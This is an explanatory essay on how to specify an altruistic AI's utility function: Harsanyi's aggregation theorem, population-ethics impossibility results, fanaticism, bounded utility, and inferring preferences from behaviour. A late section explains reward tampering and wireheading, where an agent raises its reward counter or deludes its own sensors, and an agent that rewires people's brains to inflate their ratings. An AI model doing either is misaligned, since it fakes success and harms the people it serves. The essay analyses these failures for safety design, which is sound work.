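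The proof is short for two people, Ann and Bob. Let all three utilities, theirs and the agent's, be 0 for the status quo. Let (x, y) be an outcome that gives Ann x and Bob y, and let F(x, y) be the agent's utility in that outcome. Suppose the agent can choose between two fair coin tosses. One leads to (x, 0) or (0, y), and the other leads to (x, y) or (0, 0). Both tosses give Ann an even chance of x or 0 and Bob an even chance of y or 0, so both people are indifferent between the tosses. By the Pareto condition the agent is indifferent too, and therefore F(x, y) = F(x, 0) + F(0, y).

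The last step is to show that F(x, 0) is proportional to x. If x is between 0 and 1, Ann is indifferent between (x, 0) for certain and a lottery that gives (1, 0) with probability x and the status quo otherwise. Bob's utility is 0 either way, so he is indifferent too. The agent must then also be indifferent, so F(x, 0) = xF(1, 0). A similar lottery covers larger values of x, and the same steps work for Bob. Writing a for F(1, 0) and b for F(0, 1) gives F(x, y) = ax + by. The argument needs outcomes such as (x, 0) to exist, which *Measure of Morality* (2025) guarantees by assuming that every possible list of utilities corresponds to some state of society.

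The theorem rules out a bonus for equality. For example, an agent might value the sum of Ann's and Bob's utilities minus half the gap between them. It would value a certain outcome of (4, 4) at 8, and a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) at only 5. It would therefore choose (4, 4), although Ann and Bob would both prefer the toss, which gives each of them an expected utility of 5.

*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post, applies this lesson to AI. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is the idealized-wishes proposal that Moret criticizes.) The post warns that a machine using any rule other than a weighted sum may choose something worse for everyone. Its author thinks equality is valuable only because people dislike risk, and their individual utilities already reflect that dislike. Commenters replied that anyone who dislikes a theorem's conclusion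 can reject one of its premises. They also pointed out that the theorem tacitly assumes a fixed set of people with fixed preferences, while a powerful agent could create people, destroy them or change what they want.

The weights also have to stay the same from one decision to the next, as *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) emphasizes for AI agents that serve several people. A comment under the forum post shows why. Alice values a cure for prostate cancer at 10 and a cure for breast cancer at 15, while Bob values them at 100 and 150. An AI gives Alice double weight on breast cancer, which mostly affects women, and Bob double weight on prostate cancer, which mostly affects men. The prostate cure then scores 10 + 200 = 210 and the breast cure 30 + 150 = 180, so the AI picks the prostate cure even though both people rank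 it lower.

Everyone must also use the same probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, stress this limitation because economists usually assume that people's probabilities differ. Suppose a dam would help Ann by 10 and harm Bob by 12 in a wet year, but help Bob by 10 and harm Ann by 12 in a dry one. Ann is 90 percent sure of a wet year, and Bob is 90 percent sure of a dry one. Each expects to gain 7.8, so both want the dam, but it lowers their combined welfare by 2 in either case.

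An altruistic agent can avoid this problem by using its own probabilities for everyone. Greaves cites one argument for doing so, that people are the final authority on their own tastes but not on facts. The agent would then sometimes overrule a unanimous request, and whether that helped anyone would depend on how accurate its forecasts were.

### Weights and a common scale

The theorem allows unequal weights, so Ann's could be a thousand times Bob's. Requiring equal weights does not help by itself, because the unit of each person's utility is arbitrary. If plan A gives Ann 1 and Bob 0, and plan B gives Ann 0 and Bob 1, the plans tie under equal weights. Multiplying all of Ann's numbers by ten does not change her preferences, but plan A now wins by 10 to 1. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) concludes that no version of the theorem could guarantee equal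 weights without first giving the size of the units a meaning.

One remedy is to add an impartiality condition, under which an outcome stays equally good if two people swap places in it. This works only if the theory already specifies when Ann's position is as good for her as Bob's is for him. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* includes such comparisons from the start by using one ranking that covers the lives of all individuals.

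Harsanyi justified equal weights with a thought experiment he first sketched in 1953. An observer ranks societies without knowing which member he will be, and assumes an equal chance of being each. If he follows the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, he ranks societies by their average utility. The philosopher John Rawls rejected both the equal probabilities and the use of expected utility, and argued that someone in this position would protect the worst-off. Mongin and Pivato add that if observers may form their own probabilities, they will reach different rankings, and there is no way to settle whose is right. The observer must also imagine having another person's tastes. If Alice imagines being Cleopatra, she can take up some of Cleopatra's traits, but presumably not all. The welfare ranges of other species make this harder still.

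*Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008) argues that comparisons between minds are meaningful, which many economists had denied. For example, someone who cannot use a concert ticket gives it to the friend who would enjoy it most, which requires comparing how much each friend would gain. Utilitarians need only this comparison of gains, and don't have to know which friend is happier overall. Under Rawls's rule, the agent has to identify who is worst off but not how much anyone would gain.

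Harsanyi proposed that one psychological law, V(A, R), determines how much utility a person gets from circumstances A, given characteristics R such as genes, education and life experience. If such a law exists, comparisons of utility between people have true answers, even though everyone's estimate of V is poor. He admitted that some comparisons might be impossible to make in practice, such as those that depend on whether admirers of an esoteric kind of abstract art really enjoy it or deceive themselves. An agent that becomes better at psychology could improve its estimate of V for humans, but it would have much less evidence about a digital mind with an unfamiliar design.

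A cruder method scales everybody's utilities so that their worst outcome scores 0 and their best scores 1. It doesn't require knowing how strongly anyone feels, but as a result Cardiff scores 1 both for someone who finds it blissful and for someone who dislikes it less than the other options.

Sen and the economist John Weymark also objected that even if the agent ought to maximize a sum of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, those numbers may not measure welfare. Suppose everyone's utility is the square root of their welfare. One policy gives Ann 100 units of welfare and Bob none, and another gives them 36 each. Total welfare is higher under the unequal policy (100 against 72), but total utility is higher under the equal one (12 against 10). An agent that adds these utilities is therefore a prioritarian about welfare, giving more weight to gains for people who have less.

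Greaves replies that the objection assumes welfare is a precise quantity even before anyone decides how to measure it. In Greaves's view, the word's meaning was somewhat indeterminate before decision theory, so Harsanyi was free to make it precise with von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. If so, the dispute is about words, but a designer still has to pick a scale, and the two scales lead to different policies for Ann and Bob.

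### The case for tossing a coin

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to the assumption that the agent's own ranking should satisfy the axioms. For example, a hospital might have one kidney and two patients who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. Many people think the hospital should toss a coin. But an agent that satisfies the independence axiom considers the toss no better than simply choosing a patient, because both results are equally good.

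Harsanyi held that the axioms apply to public decisions too. In *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics* (1978), he called the sure-thing principle, which is closely related to independence, "absolutely compelling" for serious policy decisions. He told critics who wanted more equality to reject his Pareto-style assumption instead, but warned that this would often mean putting equality ahead of humanitarian concerns.

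The philosopher John Broome suggested another reply, describing the outcomes more fully. "Ann gets the kidney after a fair draw" differs from "Ann gets the kidney because the surgeon picked her", and an agent may rate the first higher without breaking any axiom. But an altruistic function counts only welfare, so the fair draw can add value only if being treated fairly makes a patient's life go better. A patient who never learns how the surgeon chose may not feel any difference.

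An agent that values the coin toss for its own sake must also remember that it has already tossed. After the coin lands in Ann's favor, the agent still has one kidney and two equal patients. If it considers only the options ahead, it will prefer to toss again every time, so neither patient will ever get the kidney.

Commenters on the forum post found the same difficulty in bargaining. One person wants the universe full of paperclips, another wants it full of staples, and each has a 30 percent chance of winning a fight. Both would gain from an AI that gave each an even chance, but an AI certain to side with one of them would leave the other worse off than fighting. No agent that satisfies the axioms can prefer the even chance to both certain outcomes. The commenters discussed tossing a coin first and then building an AI whose utility function depends on the result.

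### When the agent can change who exists

Harsanyi assumes a fixed group of people, so, as he noted, maximizing the sum of their utilities is equivalent to maximizing the mean. An agent that can create minds has to choose between the two. Suppose it can bring about either ten people at welfare 10 or a thousand people at welfare 0.2, where 0 is a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Maximizing the sum favors the thousand people, whose total welfare is 200 rather than 100, while maximizing the mean favors the ten.

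| View | Ten people at 10 | A thousand people at 0.2 | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 200 | The thousand |
| Average | 10 | 0.2 | The ten |
| Critical level of 1 | 90 | −800 | The ten |

On the critical-level view, a new life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds a set level, here 1. Each of the ten people contributes 10 − 1 = 9, and each of the thousand contributes 0.2 − 1 = −0.8.

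The total view leads to what Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. For any population with excellent lives, a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better. Some philosophers accept this. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius, 2011) describes the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which is harder to accept because the larger population also contains people who suffer terribly. The total view leads to this conclusion too, since enough lives barely worth living outweigh any amount of suffering. For example, if a hundred people live at −50 and 30,000 live at 0.2, the total is −5,000 + 6,000 = 1,000, which is more than the ten happy people's total of 100.

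An agent that maximizes average welfare avoids this but does worse in other cases. Suppose ten people each have a welfare of 10. Adding a hundred people with good lives at 5 lowers the average to about 5.5, while adding one person in torment at −20 lowers it only to about 7.3, so the agent would rather create the tormented person. If everybody lived at −10, the agent would create more people at −9, since they raise the average.

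The critical-level view has a similar flaw. A thousand new people at 0.2 count as −800 and ten new people at −50 count as −510, so the agent prefers to add the ten miserable lives. The view also doesn't fully escape the Repugnant Conclusion, since a thousand people at 1.2 score 200, more than the ten people at 10. With a higher critical level, people in the large populations that win such comparisons would have better lives, but the agent would also assign negative value to more lives that people are glad to have.

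### Arrhenius's impossibility theorem

These failures might suggest that someone should look for a better formula. The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that the search cannot fully succeed. An early version of the result, in Arrhenius's *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (2000), showed that any welfare-based ranking that meets three reasonable conditions implies at least one of three counter-intuitive conclusions. The 2011 theorem uses five conditions that are individually very hard to reject:

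- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in one has the same welfare and is better off than everyone in the other, the equal population is better.
- General Non-Extreme Priority: a slight loss to one person is acceptable if it lifts enough other people from barely good lives to excellent ones.
- Non-Elitism: a slight loss to one person is acceptable if it lets enough worse-off people rise to that person's new level.
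- Weak Non-Sadism: there is some number of bad lives, at some level of badness, whose addition is no better than adding any number of good lives.
- Weak Quality Addition: whatever population already exists, adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives together with any number of lives barely worth living.

No ranking of populations satisfies all five conditions. The total view violates Weak Quality Addition, as the example of the hundred people at welfare −50 shows. The average and critical-level views violate Weak Non-Sadism.

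The full proof is long, but Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, reproduces a simpler theorem of Arrhenius's with four conditions. With invented numbers it runs as follows:

1. Start with ten people at 10.
2. Raise those ten to 11 and add 1,990 people at 0.1. Everyone who already existed gains and the new lives are good, so this is not worse (Dominance Addition).
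3. Put all 2,000 people at 0.2. Ten people lose a great deal and 1,990 gain a little, and for a large enough number the equal outcome is at least as good (Inequality Aversion).
4. Raise all 2,000 to 0.3, which is clearly better (Egalitarian Dominance).

The fourth condition, Quality, requires some population of excellent lives to be at least as good as any population of barely good ones. If the ten people at 10 are such a population, they are at least as good as the 2,000 at 0.3. But the 2,000 at 0.3 are better than the 2,000 at 0.2, the 2,000 at 0.2 are at least as good as the mixed population, and the mixed population is not worse than the original ten, so the ranking is circular. Changing the numbers does not help, because for any ranking, the conditions produce a circle with some set of numbers.

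Some philosophers avoid the conclusions of Arrhenius's theorems by denying that a finite series of small steps connects an excellent life to a barely good one. They can then hold that no number of barely good lives outweighs one excellent life. An agent with this view would have to treat some very small drop in welfare as infinitely important, and it would violate the continuity axiom.

### Leaving some comparisons open

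Eckersley took the theorem as a practical warning. Systems that allocate doctors' time or advise on prison sentences already trade some people's lives and welfare against others', so the conflicts between the theorem's conditions arise in real decisions as well as in imaginary populations. Training a system on human judgments would not remove these conflicts, because the human supervisors hold the same inconsistent principles. Eckersley thought it would be irresponsible to pick one condition to give up while there is so much disagreement about which it should be.

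The proposal is to let high-stakes systems leave some comparisons open instead of giving them a single utility function. In one version the system has a partial ordering, so it can judge one outcome better than another, judge them equal, or find that it cannot compare them. At least two of the four steps in Arrhenius's circle have to stay open, because if three hold, transitivity determines the fourth and the contradiction returns.

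In the other version, the system assigns a probability to each comparison, such as 70 percent that A is better than B. Eckersley proves that the system must then have some minimum doubt about at least one of the four steps. Any consistent ranking must break at least one step, so the probabilities of breaking them add up to at least 100 percent, and at least one is 25 percent or more. For a circle of n steps, that minimum is 1/n.

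Eckersley lists several ways to handle the open options: doing nothing, asking a human, choosing at random, treating them as equally good, looking for another option that is clearly better, and doing research to break the tie. A system that uses probabilities could also act whenever one option beats the next by a set margin and ask for help otherwise. Eckersley considers none of these ideal. Doing nothing can be a bad choice when people are dying, and choosing at random will sometimes violate one of the conditions.

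A partial ordering also lets an agent make things worse through a series of permissible choices. Suppose it cannot compare a thousand people at welfare 0.2 with ten people at either 10 or 9. It might swap ten people at 10 for the thousand, and later swap the thousand for ten people at 9, which is worse than where it started. The agent can avoid this by keeping a record of the options it has passed up.

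Eckersley also conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents with uncertain objectives would be less inclined to disempower others than agents sure of theirs. Jeffrey's defence of gaps that an agent could fill consistently only partly supports the proposal, because filling these gaps also requires giving up one of the ethical conditions.

### Tiny chances of enormous gains

Suppose the designer accepts the total view, repugnant conclusions included. A different problem then comes from the lack of any upper limit on the total. An agent can spend its budget on a vaccine that will certainly save a billion lives, or on a project with a one-in-10¹⁵ chance of creating 10³⁰ happy minds. The project's expected number of happy lives is 10¹⁵, a million times the vaccine's. The agent chooses the project and almost certainly helps nobody. (The figures are invented, but digital minds would make large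 ones easier to reach.)

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that this is hard to avoid even without expected utility. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by another 0.1 percent. Every trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the person dies that night, holding a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that had a probability below one in 10²¹ of working.

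Anyone who evaluates such trades has three options. A reckless agent accepts them all, and so gives up any certain good for a tiny chance of a large enough one. A timid agent at some point refuses an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. A third agent denies transitivity, holding that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. An agent that maximizes expected value is reckless exactly when value has no upper limit. Disasters raise the same issue. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, uses "fanaticism" for the view that a tiny chance of a large enough disaster is worse than any given bad outcome, and likewise for good outcomes.

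Beckstead and Thomas acknowledge that intuitions about such numbers may be unreliable. People cannot picture 10³⁰ lives, and anyone who heard the devil's offer would reasonably suspect a trick. An agent's own estimates are no more reliable, because it has little evidence to tell a chance of one in 10¹⁵ from one in 10²⁵. That difference would reverse the choice between the project and the vaccine.

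If total welfare is unbounded, its expected value can also be infinite or undefined. In the St Petersburg gamble, a coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the agent saves 2ⁿ lives if the first heads comes on toss n. Each possible n adds (1/2ⁿ) × 2ⁿ = 1 to the expected number of lives saved, so the sum is infinite. A gamble that saves one more life in every outcome is plainly better, but its expected value is also infinite. If the agent combines a gamble of this kind with a matching chance of losses, the expected value is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

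The St Petersburg gamble is also better than each of its own possible results, since every result is finite. An agent that has played it and saved a million lives would exchange that result for another play. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every reckless agent faces gambles like this, whether or not it uses expected utility. Such an agent must give up one of two principles that seem almost undeniable. The first is that one gamble is better than another if it is better than every result the other could have. The second is that one gamble is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

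### Putting a limit on value

A designer can prevent these problems by capping the utility function. Suppose the agent's utility is T/(T + 10 billion), where T is total welfare and one unit equals one good life. Utility is 0.5 when T is 10 billion, and it approaches 1 as T grows but never reaches it. The agent then turns down the devil's later trades, and the St Petersburg gamble has a finite expected utility.

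The cap conflicts with Harsanyi's Pareto condition. If 10 billion people each have welfare 1, the agent's utility is 0.5. Suppose a fair coin toss would either raise everyone's welfare to 2.2 or reduce it to 0. Each person's expected welfare from the toss is 1.1, so everyone prefers it. The agent's expected utility from the toss is half of 22/32, or about 0.34, so it refuses the toss even though everyone wants it.

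The cap also makes the agent's choices depend on things it cannot affect. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are nearly certain that the past was good, but cannot quite rule out a conspiracy to hide past horrors. Say there is a 99.9 percent chance that T is already 10 trillion and a 0.1 percent chance that it is zero. The agent can either add 10 million units if the past was good or add 100,000 units if it was terrible. The first option has an expected welfare gain of nearly 10 million, and the second has one of 100. But the function is almost flat at 10 trillion, so the second option raises the agent's expected utility about ten times as much. The agent therefore takes the kind of long shot that the cap was meant to prevent.

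The caution can be extreme at ordinary probabilities too. One option gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life if a fair coin lands heads and an hour of misery if it lands tails. Another gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If the utility of 10¹⁰ happy years is already very close to the cap, an agent would refuse the second option to avoid the extra second of misery.

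Ignoring small probabilities instead of capping value also causes problems. If the agent ignores every outcome less likely than some threshold, any outcome can be divided into versions so detailed that each falls below the threshold, and the agent would ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by having the agent ignore the best and worst extremes of each gamble, except to break ties. But near the threshold, the agent would no longer prefer a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives to a slightly higher chance of creating one.

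A designer who cannot decide between a capped function and an unlimited one might want the agent to split its confidence between them. If the agent then maximizes expected value across both, the unlimited function will determine its choices whenever the possible total is large enough, even if the agent has only 1 percent confidence in that function. This is because the capped function limits how much value it can assign to any outcome. Beckstead and Thomas argue that any confidence in recklessness makes such an agent reckless. For the same reason, a system that follows Eckersley's proposal and assigns probabilities to rankings must not simply average their values.

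### Infinite populations

A reckless agent, meaning one that would give up any certain finite good for a tiny chance of some larger finite good, would also give it up for the same tiny chance of an infinite good. If such an agent thought an experiment had one chance in a trillion of producing endlessly many happy lives, it would put that experiment ahead of every finite project.

An infinite population may also exist already, if the universe is infinite and life is common in it. The total welfare of infinitely many beings with good lives is infinite, and saving another million people leaves it infinite. If infinitely many beings also have bad lives, the total may be undefined. An agent that compares totals would then have no reason to help anyone.

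The agent could instead count only the differences it makes. This works while it affects finitely many beings. For example, saving a million people adds a million lives' worth of welfare to an otherwise unchanged universe. Once the agent affects infinitely many beings, impartiality can clash with the Pareto condition. Suppose beings are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the odd-numbered ones have welfare 1 and the even-numbered ones 0. The agent then raises beings 2, 6, 10 and every fourth being after that to 1. Infinitely many beings gain and none lose, so this is an improvement under the Pareto condition. But infinitely many beings are at 1 and infinitely many at 0 both before and after the change, so rearranging who has which life turns one outcome into the other. A fully impartial agent therefore has to rate the two outcomes equal.

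*Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) extends Harsanyi's approach to such cases, proving similar results without two of the four axioms. For a finite population, expected total utility still represents the ranking, although the utilities may no longer be single numbers. For an infinite population, individual utilities still determine an outcome's value, but that value is no longer simply their sum.

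### What a designer can choose

| Choice | What the designer gives up |
|---|---|
| Unlimited total | The Very Repugnant Conclusion must be acceptable, long shots dominate, and some gambles have no usable value |
| Average | The agent may create a tormented being in preference to many happy ones |
| Critical level | Enough mildly good lives count as worse than torment, and long shots still dominate |
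| Capped total | The agent refuses some gambles that everyone wants, and its choices depend on distant or past lives |
| Ignoring tiny probabilities | Trivial differences in probability near the threshold outweigh enormous differences in welfare |
| Partial or uncertain ordering | The agent needs a separate rule for comparisons that it leaves open |

The average view limits how much a small chance of a huge payoff can count if each being's welfare has a ceiling, but the welfare of digital minds might not have one. A designer can combine some of these approaches, for example by capping a critical-level total, but then has to accept the drawbacks of both.

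How much these drawbacks matter depends on what the agent can do. If it cures a painful disease that affects people who already exist and changes nothing else, every rule in the table that can compare the outcomes counts this as an improvement. The Pareto condition supports it even in an infinite universe. The rules give different rankings mainly when the agent decides who will exist or gambles with the welfare of whole populations. A cautious designer could let the agent act alone on decisions like the cure and require it to ask people about the rest. Such an agent would not create happy digital minds without permission, which could mean forgoing most of the good it could do if the total view is correct.

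## Writing the function so that a machine can apply it

Every rule for combining welfare needs a list of beings and a measure of how well each is doing. A machine starts with only sensor readings and a model that predicts later readings from earlier ones, and that model may contain nothing labeled "Ann" or "pain". Harsanyi's theorem takes the people and their utilities as given, so a designer who wants to use it must first tell the machine how to identify the people and estimate their utilities.

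Some designers have written formulas that pick out beings and their welfare directly from a model of the world. Others specify the goal indirectly, by giving the machine a procedure for working out what people want, or what they would want if they were wiser.

### Finding agents in a physical world

Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, starts from a cellular automaton, a world with no built-in agents. It consists of cells that each hold one of a few values, and a fixed rule that determines the whole pattern at each moment from the pattern at the moment before. A person and a stone in this world are both patterns of cells, and Oesterheld calls any such pattern a structure.

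The method needs the full history of the world, a prior probability for every possible utility function, and an estimate of how likely a rational chooser with a given goal would be to pick a given structure. It combines them with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) / P(s)

Here s is a structure and u is a utility function it might have. The prior P(u) is higher for simple functions than for complicated ones. P(s | u) is the probability that someone who wanted to maximize u would have chosen to put s in the world at that moment. A structure that is unusually good at keeping itself warm therefore probably has a utility function that favors warmth. Nearly every structure increases entropy, so someone who wanted more entropy would have no special reason to choose a person. The formula therefore gives little weight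 to the idea that people want entropy.

A structure's welfare is then the average of its possible utility functions, weighted by their probabilities:

W(s) = sum over all u of P(u | s) × u(h)

where h is the history of the world. In an invented example, a structure has an 80 percent chance of wanting warmth and a 20 percent chance of wanting company. If the history scores 0.9 for warmth and 0.2 for company, its welfare is 0.72 + 0.04 = 0.76. The machine adds up this figure for every structure at every moment. It doesn't need a separate test for which structures are agents, because a stone gets nearly all its probability from utility functions that have the same value whatever happens, and those cannot affect any decision.

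In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Oesterheld treats the lack of a dividing line as an advantage, because nobody has rigorously defined life or consciousness and any threshold would give two nearly identical creatures very different moral standing. Some people fear that a machine would follow its principle to a conclusion that nobody wants. Oesterheld replies that a machine that satisfies preferences would have no reason to act on such a conclusion. This reply depends on the machine inferring preferences correctly, and it is weaker when the machine can create new minds whose preferences differ from ours.

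Oesterheld acknowledges the formula's defects. No computer could evaluate it, even in principle, because it sums over all possible utility functions and uses an incomputable prior. Applying it to the real world would require information about every particle. Estimating P(s | u) requires a theory of rational choice, which decision theorists still dispute. The formula also does not specify how to put different structures' utilities on a common scale. Trivial agents with trivial wants might dominate the sum, and nobody can check whether they do because the sum is incomputable.

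The sum also covers every finite set of cells. Ann counts as a structure, and so do Ann without one fingertip and many other overlapping patterns with much the same goals. A large body contains far more of these patterns than a small one, which may give it more weight for no moral reason. The formula also doesn't require a structure to have experiences, so it can count a thermostat's "preference" for 20 degrees. To make the formula altruistic in the sense used here, a designer would have to multiply each term by the probability that the structure is sentient.

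Three years later, Oesterheld's *Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-being in Physicalist World Models* adapted the formula to a kind of happiness, which it equates with believing that one's preferences are satisfied. It replaces u(h), how well things really are, with the value of u expected from the being's physical state alone. For example, suppose Anna cares mainly about the environment, and her brain holds traces of years of reading and travel that suggest the environment is in bad shape. The formula rates her as unhappy, even if the environment has improved without her knowing.

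But people don't always believe what their evidence supports. Bob knows accident statistics that imply he has a 0.01 percent chance of dying in a car crash next year, but he thinks he is an unusually good driver and puts the chance at 0.0001 percent, so he is happier than the formula implies. The formula also gives old beliefs as much weight as new ones, although news of a lottery win seems to raise happiness more than years of knowing that one is rich.

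### What a choice reveals

A machine that cannot scan every particle can still watch what people do. Suppose Ann has a headache, and a pill would relieve it but make her drowsy. The machine thinks it equally likely that she cares more about relief or more about staying alert, and it assumes that she picks what she wants more 90 percent of the time. (All numbers in this example are invented.) She refuses the pill. The probability that she cares more about staying alert rises to

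(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

After a second refusal it is nearly 99 percent, and after five it is above 99.99 percent.

But suppose Ann badly wants relief and refuses the pill because she believes, despite all the evidence her doctor has shown her, that a single one will make her an addict. The machine is now almost certain of something false about what she wants, and more observations of the same kind will only make it more certain. If it controls her medicine, it will leave her in pain and count that as respecting her wishes.

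The machine does better if it considers this possibility from the start. The table gives "wants relief but fears the pill" a prior of 10 percent. After two refusals, a friend talks Ann out of any fear she has, and she takes the pill.

| Explanation | At the start | After two refusals | After she takes the pill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants relief, has no fear | 45% | 1% | 4% |
| Wants relief, fears the pill | 10% | 18% | 64% |
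| Wants to stay alert | 45% | 81% | 32% |

More refusals from Ann can't change the ratio between the last two rows, because both explanations predict them equally well. Telling the explanations apart takes a different kind of evidence, and even that is open to dispute, since a machine could also suppose that Ann really wants to stay alert and gave in to a persuasive friend. Any behaviour fits many combinations of goals and mistakes, so the machine has to start with some assumptions about how people make mistakes.

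Asking people for the reasons behind their choices is of limited help. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) recounts experiments in which men chose the more attractive of two photographs of women. The researchers sometimes secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected, and many of the men happily explained why they had chosen it.

### Separate weights for helping and harming

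In the *UCaRtMaAI paper*, Freeman (2007) proposes a design called UCaRtMaAI ("Using Compassion and Respect to Motivate an Artificial Intelligence"), which infers what people want from their behaviour and gives harm more weight than help. The AI watches everyone's past behaviour and looks for the simplest explanations of all of it at once, including what each person believes and how much they value different situations. These values, or utilities, are whole numbers in a fixed range, such as 0 to 1,023, and the AI acts on a weighted combination of them.

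Critics on SL4, the mailing list where Freeman discussed the design, asked how the AI would interpret a simple request such as "please get an apple for me". What the speaker wants depends on what he expects the AI to do, which depends on what the AI thinks he expects, and so on. Freeman replied that each candidate explanation includes a guess about the speaker's expectations, and that the preference for simple explanations keeps the loop short.

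The weights are the unusual part. According to *Compassion vs Respect; Exponential discounting of utility* (Freeman, 2007), the AI multiplies each person's gain by a compassion coefficient c and each person's loss by a respect coefficient r:

value of an action = c × (sum of gains) − r × (sum of losses)

When r equals c, the AI takes from anyone whenever someone else would gain slightly more than that person would lose, and it could even take internal organs. When r is far larger than c, it does almost nothing, since nearly every action harms somebody a little. Freeman observes that if an AI had to breathe and had respect but no compassion, it would probably kill itself to stop using up other people's oxygen.

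Freeman wanted the ratio of r to c to be as high as possible while still leaving the AI willing to prevent most violent crime, and guessed that about 10 would work. In an invented example, taking a kidney by force harms the donor by 20 and helps the patient by 60. With c = 1 and r = 1, the net value is 60 − 20 = 40, so the AI takes the kidney. With r = 10, the value is 60 − 200 = −140, so it doesn't. Stopping an assault helps the victim by 100 and harms the attacker by 5. With r = 10, the value is 100 − 50 = 50, so the AI intervenes. With r = 30, the value is 100 − 150 = −50, so it would not.

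This rule weights a person's utility differently depending on whether they gain or lose, so it is not a weighted sum of utilities in Harsanyi's sense, and it violates the Pareto condition. Suppose a fair coin toss gives 10 to either Ann or Bob and takes 4 from the other. Each expects to gain 3, so both want the toss, but the AI values either result at 10 − 40 = −30 and refuses. The rule also needs a baseline for measuring gains and losses. If the AI stops delivering food that people have come to rely on, this counts as a harm when the baseline is continued deliveries, but only as a failure to help when it is no deliveries.

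In *AI Motivated by Compassion and Respect*, a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, Peter (2007) objected that Freeman was adjusting parameters to get intuitive answers in familiar cases. If respect for property is good for people, an AI that understands what they want should discover this without a special coefficient. Peter also found no clear explanation of how the AI would infer utilities from behaviour. The first objection depends on the AI inferring people's wishes correctly, but a heavy penalty for harm is most useful when the AI may get them wrong. An AI that has misread Ann's wishes does less damage if it is reluctant to take anything from her.

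Freeman also considered how the AI should weigh present against future benefits. If it discounts future utility by 10 percent a year while its resources grow by 20 percent, it values giving $1 of help today less than giving $1.20 of help next year. The same is true every year, so the AI keeps postponing its help, and the people it is meant to serve may die before receiving any.

### Rewarding a counter instead of the world

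A perfect formula for welfare does no good if the agent can raise its score without helping anyone. Omohundro describes a chess program that records its wins in a memory register. If its goal refers to the number in the register, its best plan is to write in the largest number that fits and stop playing. An altruistic agent with a register called "total welfare" could do the same while everyone starved. Researchers call this reward tampering or wireheading. The second name comes from experiments in the 1950s in which rats pressed a bar to electrically stimulate the reward centres of their own brains.

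In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004) gives two more examples. An AI that people reward by pressing a button when it pleases them may fill the solar system with ever-larger records of its total reward. An AI trained to make people smile may fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard admits he made a similar mistake in 2001, when he proposed that AI should learn from the happiness in human faces and voices.

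Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau later described a simple version of the problem, in which agents can use a "delusion box" to rewrite their own observations. An agent that maximizes reward signals chooses the box because it can then set the reward it observes.

Hibbard's remedy is a model-based utility function. The agent learns a model of the world from its observations, and the function assigns values to states of the modelled world instead of to the observations. The agent then gains nothing by faking an observation, and it loses information it needs.

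In one of Hibbard's examples, an agent scores lower if it deludes itself. A hidden switch takes a random position, on or off, and keeps it for four time steps before taking a new one. The agent scores a point each time it predicts the switch correctly. If it keeps watching, it has to guess at the first step and gets the other three right, for an average of (0.5 + 3) / 4 = 0.875. If it overwrites its view of the switch, it has to guess every time and averages 0.5, so it keeps watching.

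This protection has limits. In a fully predictable world, an agent that had learned the rules would no longer need to observe it, although Hibbard argues that the real world always has some randomness. The agent's model may also be wrong. An agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer could shoot itself while trying to dry its hair. If the utility function measures how satisfied people are, the agent can still raise that measure by altering the people.

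### Judging the future by today's values

Hibbard developed the model-based function into a full design. He doubted that anyone could write human values as rules, and pointed out that translation software became more accurate when it learned from large amounts of real language instead of linguists' rules. But only a powerful AI can learn values accurately, and such an AI is dangerous until it has the right ones.

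His solution is to build two agents. The first agent only learns, using conversations supplied by simple surrogate programs that each talk to one person. It produces a model of the world that includes a model of each person. The second agent acts, and it judges a possible future by having every modelled person rate that future from 0 to 1 and averaging the ratings.

In the obvious version, the people who give the ratings are those who will live in that future. Suppose the agent can either cure a disease, which they would rate at 0.8, or operate on everybody's brain so that they rate anything at 1. (These numbers are invented.) It chooses the surgery. Hibbard prevents this by having people as they are today rate the future:

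U(h) = average over all people d of f(r(d, today, h))

Here r(d, today, h) is the rating that the model of person d, as d is now, would give to future h after exploring a detailed simulation of it. If today's people rate the surgery at 0.1, the agent chooses the cure. It also gains nothing by creating people who are easy to please, because it counts only the ratings of people on today's list.

The function f, which could be a square root, gives extra weight to those who rate a future badly, much as a prioritarian would.

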